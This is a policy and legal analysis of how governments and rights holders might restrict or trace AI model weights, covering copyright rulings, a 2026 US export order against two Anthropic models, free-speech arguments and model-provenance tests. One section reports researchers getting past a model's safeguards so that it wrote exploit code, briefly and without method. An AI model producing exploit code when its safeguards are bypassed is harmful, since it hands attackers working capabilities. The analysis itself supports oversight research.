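The child-image offence may not yet be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In late August the official text still marked the offence as not in force, so police could not have charged anyone under it by then. They could use older laws against people who made or kept the images themselves.

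A related offence, covering tools that make fake intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 29 June. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids making, adapting or supplying these tools, with a maximum sentence of three years. It does not forbid possessing them, which makes sense because they can also make images of consenting adults. A court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating images without consent, so a seller cannot escape liability just by calling it something else. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent this use. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police forces guidance on the offence in October.

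### Copyright in the weights

Copyright law could restrict copies of a model without any new ban. Each unauthorized copy of a protected work is generally unlawful, so if a model's weights contain such copies, everyone who uploads or downloads the weights may infringe. The owner of the work would not have to show that the model was dangerous or belonged to a restricted class. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether weights can contain copies.

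In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training partway through the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", namely the model itself.

The High Court rejected Getty's secondary copyright infringement claim on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, so model weights could in principle qualify. But an infringing copy must be or contain a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual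 Observatory, she described the weights as the product of patterns the model had learned in training.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty had not argued that the pictures were stored in the weights. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, noting that the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

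A win for Getty would affect open-weight models most. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out that Stability imports weights into the UK only for the downloadable version of its model. The web version's weights stay on servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe. Stability could then keep serving British customers by hosting the model abroad, but British websites that offered the weights might infringe.

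GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that having the lyrics in the weights counted as reproduction even though no text was stored there in readable form. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover this reproduction in the weights, and that OpenAI rather than its users was responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

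The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. GEMA could show that the models output whole lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. The courts also applied different laws. But the Munich court's reasoning is much more useful to someone who wants to stop weights from circulating.

Suppose M had memorised one of the nine songs. By the Munich court's reasoning, L would copy the lyrics by uploading M to H, Firm F by downloading M and again by uploading its medical version, and Clinic D by downloading that version. The songwriter might have a claim over each of these four acts, whereas L places M on the EU market only once. But the Munich case concerned models that OpenAI hosted, so the court did not have to decide what happens when other people pass the weights on.

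Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini system infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court. Liability for a response also does not settle whether the model's weights contain a copy.

Copyright is an unreliable way to control dangerous models, because whether a model has memorised a song is unrelated to whether it can help someone attack a hospital. The claim belongs to the copyright owner, who may prefer to sell L a licence. The owner would also need evidence that each derivative still contained the lyrics, since further training or compression might have erased them. L could remove the song from its training data and release an equally dangerous model that infringed no copyright.

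## Legal powers to restrict weights, and their limits

Export control is quicker to use than new offences, which need legislation, or copyright claims, which need an owner willing to sue. Under this existing power, a US official can restrict a technology by writing to a single company. In June 2026 the government used it against two of Anthropic's hosted models, and Anthropic switched both off within hours. Export control does little against weights that anyone can download. A new law to restrict those weights might conflict with the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

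### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. When BIS controls an item, companies need a licence to export it, either to any country or only to particular countries or buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". The definition also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed-export rule covers source code (the text programmers write) but not object code (the version a computer runs). Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange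 technology in speech or writing.

Suppose Lab L is an American company that has not yet published Model M, and BIS requires a licence to export M's weights to any country. L would need a licence to send the weights to a data centre in Toronto, and probably also to give a copy to a Canadian engineer in its Ohio office.

The regulations normally stop applying once a technology is "published", meaning that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exception to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exception is also practical, because requiring an export licence cannot keep a foreign army from reading a public website. L's upload of M to Host H would therefore probably take M outside the rules. It is less certain that a model counts as published if its licence limits who may redistribute the files, even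 though anyone can download them.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on its control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting them generally required a licence, with an exception for recipients based in 18 allied countries. BIS chose to control weights because training a new set takes large clusters of chips, whereas a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or easier to copy. It wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security.

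The entry did not cover published weights or the weights of some closed models. According to the National Law Review, a company might have to compare its closed model with published ones to find out whether the entry applied. The entry also covered some weights trained abroad in data centres that used advanced chips subject to US rules.

M was trained with 3×10^25 operations, so the entry would not have covered it in any case. If L had trained a successor with 1.2×10^26 operations and kept it closed, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to one trusted hospital in Brazil, which was not among the 18 countries. Yet L could have published the same weights worldwide without a licence. Exempting publication makes sense if the purpose is to stop theft and secret transfers, but much less sense if the danger comes from what the model can do.

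An article in Just Security attributes the exclusion partly to the intense backlash against California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have made developers responsible for derivatives of their models. It also argues that controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should instead judge each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date set by BIS, that it was rescinding it. The department said the rule had stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, no specific control on weights was in use when the department took up the subject again a year later.

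### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

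Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's description of the government's position, which was that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and complained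 that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic later tested other models on the one flaw for which Fable had written exploit code. All of them produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. If it is correct, the order removed a capability that people could still get from other models, which is the main point of *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

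The government first eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

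The order may also have influenced other companies. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without a licence requirement.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

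Even if Fable was a controlled technology, someone who types a question and reads the reply may not have received an export, because users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it. The bill was still pending in June.

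Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing access to a hosted model with object code. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat access to a hosted model more strictly, since that access reveals less.

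Rozenshtein suggests a different basis, which is that some of a model's replies might themselves count as technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This reading would justify controlling dangerous replies, but it would not easily justify withholding a model that also gives harmless ones, unless the company's filters were too weak to separate the two. The letter named the models and did not mention particular replies.

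A more basic problem, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is that officials designed these rules for individual transfers and then applied them to a service that anyone can call. An exporter can check a shipment's recipient beforehand, but a hosted model may serve millions of unknown users a day.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that the company dropped the case once access returned. The courts therefore settled none of these questions. The government could send a similar letter again, and the company receiving it would also have to choose between obeying at once and challenging an untested power.

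### The same order against Model M

If Lutnick had sent L the same letter about M after 10,000 people had downloaded it, L could have switched off its own service, but the downloaded copies would have kept running. The licence requirement might not have applied, because M was already published.

A letter sent the day before L's upload would have been much more useful, because M's weights would still have been unpublished and L would have had the only copies. But BIS would have needed to know about M in advance. The voluntary federal review of new models might have warned it, but apparently excludes open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that any downloader can remove.

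Even a well-timed restriction may not stop a foreign developer. When Moonshot uploads weights from Beijing, no American company is exporting anything. US rules can sometimes cover foreign products made with American technology, as entry 4E091 did for certain closed weights, but a Chinese company that does not depend on American suppliers or customers can ignore a letter from the US government.

Export controls still have some effect through chips. A government has some chance of noticing an order for the 10,000 chips used to train M, but running M takes only ten, so a country that cannot buy enough chips to train M can still run a published copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI with export controls and should concentrate on regulating AI at home. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*,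 similarly argues that such controls no longer determine which country leads. Even if both conclusions are right, chip controls could still slow the training of new models.

### Powers against Chinese open-weight models

The US officials who considered restricting Chinese models after Kimi K3's release had several powers to choose from, and Congress could create others. Each affects different people:

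| Power | What it restricts | Effect on published Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exports to a named foreign company | None directly, since a download goes the other way |
| Financial sanctions | Americans' dealings with a named company | Could stop payments and services; free downloads may be exempt |
| Rules on foreign information technology | Americans' purchase or use of technology from a foreign adversary | Could stop open business use; private copies are hard to find |
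| Liability for hosts | Websites and cloud companies that offer the model | Could remove the easiest sources; existing copies remain |

The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign companies to which Americans may not send controlled items without a licence. The Commerce Department added Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has since published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips, and so to train new models, but it does not stop Americans from downloading weights the company has already published.

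Sanctions go further, because they can forbid almost any dealing with a company. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress added this exception, known as the Berman Amendment, so that sanctions would not block the exchange of ideas. Legion LegalTech argued that the amendment protected Fable, and Moonshot's American users could make the same argument about Kimi's weights. The argument would look stronger for a free download than for a paid service.

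Payments may matter more to Chinese developers than their free downloads suggest. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's open models with Huawei's strategy in telecommunications: give the weights away, sell products around them, and profit from the resulting dependence. If that is right, sanctions could hurt a developer's business even while its weights kept circulating, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy from using it.

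A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a more direct power over imports by letting it block transactions in information technology that a foreign adversary could exploit. In 2024 the department used this authority to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The ban could cut off Kaspersky's customers and regular updates, but a model that works offline needs neither customers nor updates.

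No general ban on Chinese weights appears to have been in force by early December 2026. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for competing instead, by making safer American open-weight models a national priority. That would give companies a reason to stop using Chinese models, but people who want a model without safeguards would have no reason to switch.

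### The free-speech argument

The case against licensing the publication of weights rests on three premises:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are like code.
3. A rule that requires official permission before someone may publish speech is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.

If all three are true, the government could almost never require L to get a licence before uploading M.

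The premise about code comes from 1990s disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission under the export rules of the time. Bernstein sued and won, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that his source code was protected. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

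That opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then let Bernstein publish, and the dispute ended without a new decision. Campaigners still cite the case for the slogan that code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. That case is a firmer precedent because the court never withdrew its opinion.

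Neither case rules out all restrictions on code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could therefore agree that weights are like code and still uphold a restriction on them.

### Whether weights are like code

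The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, told the US government that it might have to tailor its policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that the encryption cases do not protect the sharing of weights in general. People share weights mainly so that computers can use them. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his source code, but nobody can learn much from M's 400 billion numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software.

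On this view, weights are not speech merely because someone could learn from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works but does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise almost any object would be protected, since every object conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein and the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield applied the argument to SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They concluded that a court should judge such a law by intermediate scrutiny at most. That test would require the government to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more expression than it needs to. They accept that some AI laws would fail, such as one forbidding models to criticise the government.

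Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view without relying on the comparison with code. He argues that the algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which governments may regulate fairly freely, but the weights are data that represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and the Supreme Court has long protected editorial choices of this kind.

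Paradis also rejects the objection that weights shouldn't be protected because nobody can read them, pointing out that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the music is protected. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a disc plays back the songs that someone put on it, whereas M can produce endless sentences that nobody at L has thought of or agrees with. Paradis concedes that weights are a much more abstract form of the original, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

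If he is right, a court would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Suppose Congress writes the limit from the earlier hacking test into law and bans the publication of any model that, like M, exceeds the limit and lacks safeguards. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have a good chance of defending the ban, because it depends on what M can do and not on any opinion expressed. Under strict scrutiny, L could argue that delaying publication by a few months and giving defenders early access would protect the public almost as well.

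Each side's arguments could be used against it in other cases. If a developer persuades a court that its weights contain the speech it trained on, copyright owners may cite that argument against it in another case. If the government argues that weights resemble object code because only machines read them, a company could answer that the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The government would then have to argue that weights are "technology", as BIS classified them in 2025, but not expression.

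Rozenshtein's view seems more likely to prevail if a law covers only dangerous abilities, because *Corley* allowed restrictions even on code that people can read. But no court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, were still exploring the question in April, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, called the answer unclear in late October.

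A ban on foreign weights could also fail on First Amendment grounds. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none, but its American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American user of Kimi's weights could claim a similar right to receive them, but would first have to show that the weights, or what people do with them, are speech.

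### Files for 3D-printed guns

Courts have faced a similar problem with computer files that a machine can use to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published such files in 2013, and the State Department, citing the rules on arms exports, told it to take them down. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, because of possible harm to national security. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech, but a dissenting judge relied on *Corley* to argue that they were protected.

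Changes to the rules then complicated the case. The government argued in 2021 that the company's claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated exports of the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D. Tex., 2023). Responsibility had passed to the Commerce Department, which added a clause to its own regulations that keeps gun files under export control even after someone posts them on the internet, if they are ready to load into a printer or machine tool.

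Commerce could try a similar rule for models, keeping weights above some level of danger controlled after publication. L would then need a licence to upload M, and H might need one to keep offering M to foreigners. The department wrote the exception for published technology into its own regulations, so it could narrow the exception without waiting for Congress. Such a rule would be harder to apply than the gun clause. An official can see that a file makes a gun, but M's files look much like those of a harmless model, and people use M mostly for lawful work.

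### Building speech safeguards into a licence

Vagle proposes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This would be sensible, since a court might otherwise strike down the whole system. It would also protect developers from officials who dislike a company or its opinions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly would treat restrictions on open release as a prior restraint by an agency, even though they think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.

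The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film. The censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have failed this standard, if it applied. The order took effect at once, had no end date and did not explain the danger. The company or its customers would have had to go to court themselves to challenge it. A better system for M might give BIS 60 days to test the model, require written reasons for a refusal and send the dispute to a judge within weeks. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, because publicly explaining how M helps with an attack could help an attacker.

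The film model fits weights badly in one respect. If BIS missed its deadline and L published M, a later ruling could not recover the copies, whereas a court could still stop further screenings of a film that a cinema had shown after the Maryland board missed its deadline. Congress could let BIS ask a judge for a short extension when testing reveals a serious danger, but each extension would make the system look more like the open-ended restraint that *Freedman* forbids.

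## Tracing copies and derivatives

Every restriction described so far, from a ban on release to an export licence, applies to particular models. To enforce a restriction against a stranger's upload, an authority has to show that the file is the restricted model or comes from it. Suppose Model M is restricted. Company B's renamed copy, B-1, is easy to identify. Firm F's medical version is harder to identify, and Model N, which Company R trained only on M's answers, contains none of M's weights.

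Investigators have five main methods, and which ones they can use depends mostly on whether they can obtain the suspect model's weights or can only send it questions.

| Method | Access needed | Still works after | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing file hashes | The file, or a hash the host has stored | Renaming | Any change to the file, including compression |
| Reading declared ancestry | The model's public page | Any change, if the uploader is honest | Omitting the parent or naming a false one |
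| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Renaming, most further training, moderate compression, many merges | Distillation; sometimes heavy pruning or deliberate rearrangement |
| Testing for a planted mark | Often only online access, plus the developer's secret | Renaming | Further training, merging or editing may remove the mark |
| Comparing answers | Online access to the suspect | Renaming, compression, ordinary further training | Very heavy retraining, or a provider who recognises the test |

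### Hashes and declared ancestry

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern formula different files practically never do. B-1's hash would therefore match M's, whatever B called the copy. Hugging Face already compares hashes to avoid storing the same file twice, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports about 1.18 million exact duplicates, many of them re-uploads, among 5.6 million model files.

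But changing one of M's 400 billion parameters, or saving M in another format, produces a completely different hash. A mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that a model wasn't copied or derived from M, although a match is close to conclusive.

Investigators can next read what the uploader has declared. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declarations to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 declared derivatives in a tree spanning five generations. If M were restricted, an authority could use its tree to get a first list of derivatives within minutes.

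The list would be incomplete, because the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the site's models name a parent. Some of the others have no parent, because their developers trained them from scratch.

Uploaders often name the parent model somewhere other than the declared field. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) extracted a possible parent's name for 93.46% of the models in its dataset, using leftover configuration files as well as the declared field. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple search of the text on models' pages found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, even without the field. Much of the missing ancestry is therefore probably due to carelessness, but someone who wanted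 to hide a copy of M would delete these traces.

### Licences and model cards along the chain

Licences are poor evidence of where a model came from, because people change them. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15%. The change was usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. The child's model card was also about half as long as the parent's on average.

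More licence terms disappear when someone builds a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Application developers kept licences written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the coding model StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's type of licence.

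*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same group, found that 35.5% of such steps removed restrictive clauses. The figure is probably lower because it includes steps from models that had no restrictive clauses.

Even permissive licences usually require people to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text. When a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. The two 2026 studies cover popular models with declared training data, so the rates may differ for other models. Still, if Lab L's licence required every derivative to name M, L could not count on that notice reaching Clinic D.

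### Comparing weights

Further training usually changes each weight only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with three models fine-tuned from it and found that most of the differences in weights were close to zero. The differences were much larger when they compared it with three models from another family with an almost identical design. F's medical training was light, so its version would probably still closely resemble M.

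An investigator also has to know how much resemblance could arise by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using the fact that processing units within a layer have no natural order, since rearranging them together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. If two developers started from separate random weights, the order of units in one model is unrelated to the order in the other.

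One version of the test shuffles the first model's units 99 times, then checks whether the original model resembles the suspect model more closely than every shuffled version does. If the two models were unrelated, the original would be the closest match only 1% of the time. Faster forms of the test can give far smaller probabilities of a chance match.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2.

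Someone can defeat the simple tests by reordering a model's units before uploading it, which takes little effort and does not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches the units by their activity. It still identified a derivative after they retrained one of its layers from scratch, a result they repeated for 32 layers in turn. The test's output is not an exact probability, but it behaved much like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

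*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares models' weights without downloading them in full, reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. On a scale where identical weights score 1, a four-bit compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model. But with compression this strong, the tool may not be able to tell a compressed copy from a lightly retrained one.

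The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model if the investigator supplies the likely parents. For one merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. The estimates can be misleading if the list of parents is incomplete.

Larger changes to a model's structure make derivatives harder to trace. The tool found no match for a 48-layer model that its makers had built by expanding a 32-layer one. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that simple comparisons of weights failed after aggressive pruning, which deletes parts of a model, but that a method based on the model's internal attention patterns still worked. No comparison of weights can link N to M, because R started N from new random weights.

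Even a strong match does not prove that one model came from the other, since both may descend from a third. If L had built M on an older open-weight model, thousands of unrestricted models might match M because they share that ancestor. Investigators would then need upload dates or training records to establish the order of events.

The accused also needs to be able to check the result. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported in July 2025 a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. An authority could avoid such a stalemate by using a published method and keeping the files it compared.

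### Planted marks and online answers

If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, investigators usually cannot see its weights. L might have prepared for this by planting a mark in M, such as training it to answer a secret, meaningless phrase with a particular ten-digit number. An unrelated model would almost never produce that number by chance, so a correct reply would be strong evidence that the suspect model was copied or derived from M.

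*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) points out that this works only if the developer marked the model in advance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) adds that planting a mark may make a model perform worse and that ordinary customisation can remove the mark. L would also have to reveal the phrase to prove its case in open court, and anyone running a copy of M could then filter the phrase out.

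If a model has no mark, investigators can compare its answers with those of other models. Nikolić and colleagues gave models random fragments of text and recorded the next word or word-piece each produced. Their test counts a suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with one possible parent significantly more often than with any other model in the comparison. In a trial on more than 600 models, with 3,000 fragments per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. Using more fragments found more derivatives but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models.

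Zhang and colleagues identify related models by asking multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in an unusual way, then checking whether the other model makes the same mistakes. They tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, using 40 questions for each original. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the method identified 87.8% of related ones. Four rival methods, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, identified at most 19.4%. But when every model received its questions in the same plain format, the best rival identified 81.6%. An error rate measured under one set of conditions may therefore be badly wrong under another.

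Some of the related models in this test were distilled, so comparing answers might link N to M when comparing weights cannot. But most of the related models were not distilled, and none had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than M. Neither study tested a provider trying to avoid detection, who could recognise the test questions and change the answers.

### When one flag in three is right

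Suppose a host scans 2,000,000 models, of which 1,000 derive from M. The test catches 99% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models:

correct flags = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

false alarms = 0.001 × 1,999,000 = 1,999

share of flags that are correct = 990 ÷ (990 + 1,999) ≈ 33%

Only about one flag in three is right, because unrelated models outnumber derivatives by almost 2,000 to one. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, the scan would produce 878 correct flags and 19,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 24 would be right. The scan would not match the much higher share of correct flags that Nikolić and colleagues report, because most of the models they tested were derivatives, including 383 of the 531 in the larger of their two collections.

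Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons, but that result is statistically compatible with an actual false-match rate of almost 3%. A rate that high would mean more than 50,000 false alarms in this scan.

A host that automatically removed every flagged model would take down two unrelated models for each derivative of M. Automatic removal makes sense for hash matches, where false alarms practically never happen. After any other flag, the host should check further. Running a second test, with the same error rates, on the 2,989 flagged models would leave about 980 derivatives and two unrelated models. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is more plausible if one test compares weights and the other compares answers.

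The court needs to know the chance that a flagged model is a derivative. If the scan is the only evidence, that chance is one in three, too low even for a civil claim, which the claimant must show is more likely true than not. A prosecutor might say that the test is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but that figure is the chance that the test flags an unrelated model.

The same flag is much stronger evidence against a model that investigators already had reason to suspect. Suppose they test only models named in tips, and half the tips are right. Among 100 such models, the test would flag 49.5 derivatives and 0.05 unrelated models on average, so 99.9% of the flags would be correct. The best comparisons of weights can make a chance match so unlikely that the number of models scanned hardly matters. The dispute would then be over whether something else explains the match, such as both models being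 derived from a third. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on their scores alone, and recommend considering them alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

### Compulsory ancestry records

Tracing would be easier if uploaders had to say where their models came from. Horwitz and colleagues propose a single map of the world's models, with software filling the gaps by examining the weights. Chae and colleagues call for minimum disclosure requirements for every developer and a standard model card that names the models that influenced a new one, including any that generated its training data. Jewitt and colleagues suggest in *Don't Trust the Label* that hosting sites warn users about lost licence terms and automatically produce a bill of materials listing each model's components.

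The small disclosure duty suggested earlier could include requiring modifiers such as F to name the parent model. The record would be useful even if nobody restricted M, because L could find F and warn it about a newly discovered flaw. For distilled models such as N, a declaration may be the best evidence available.

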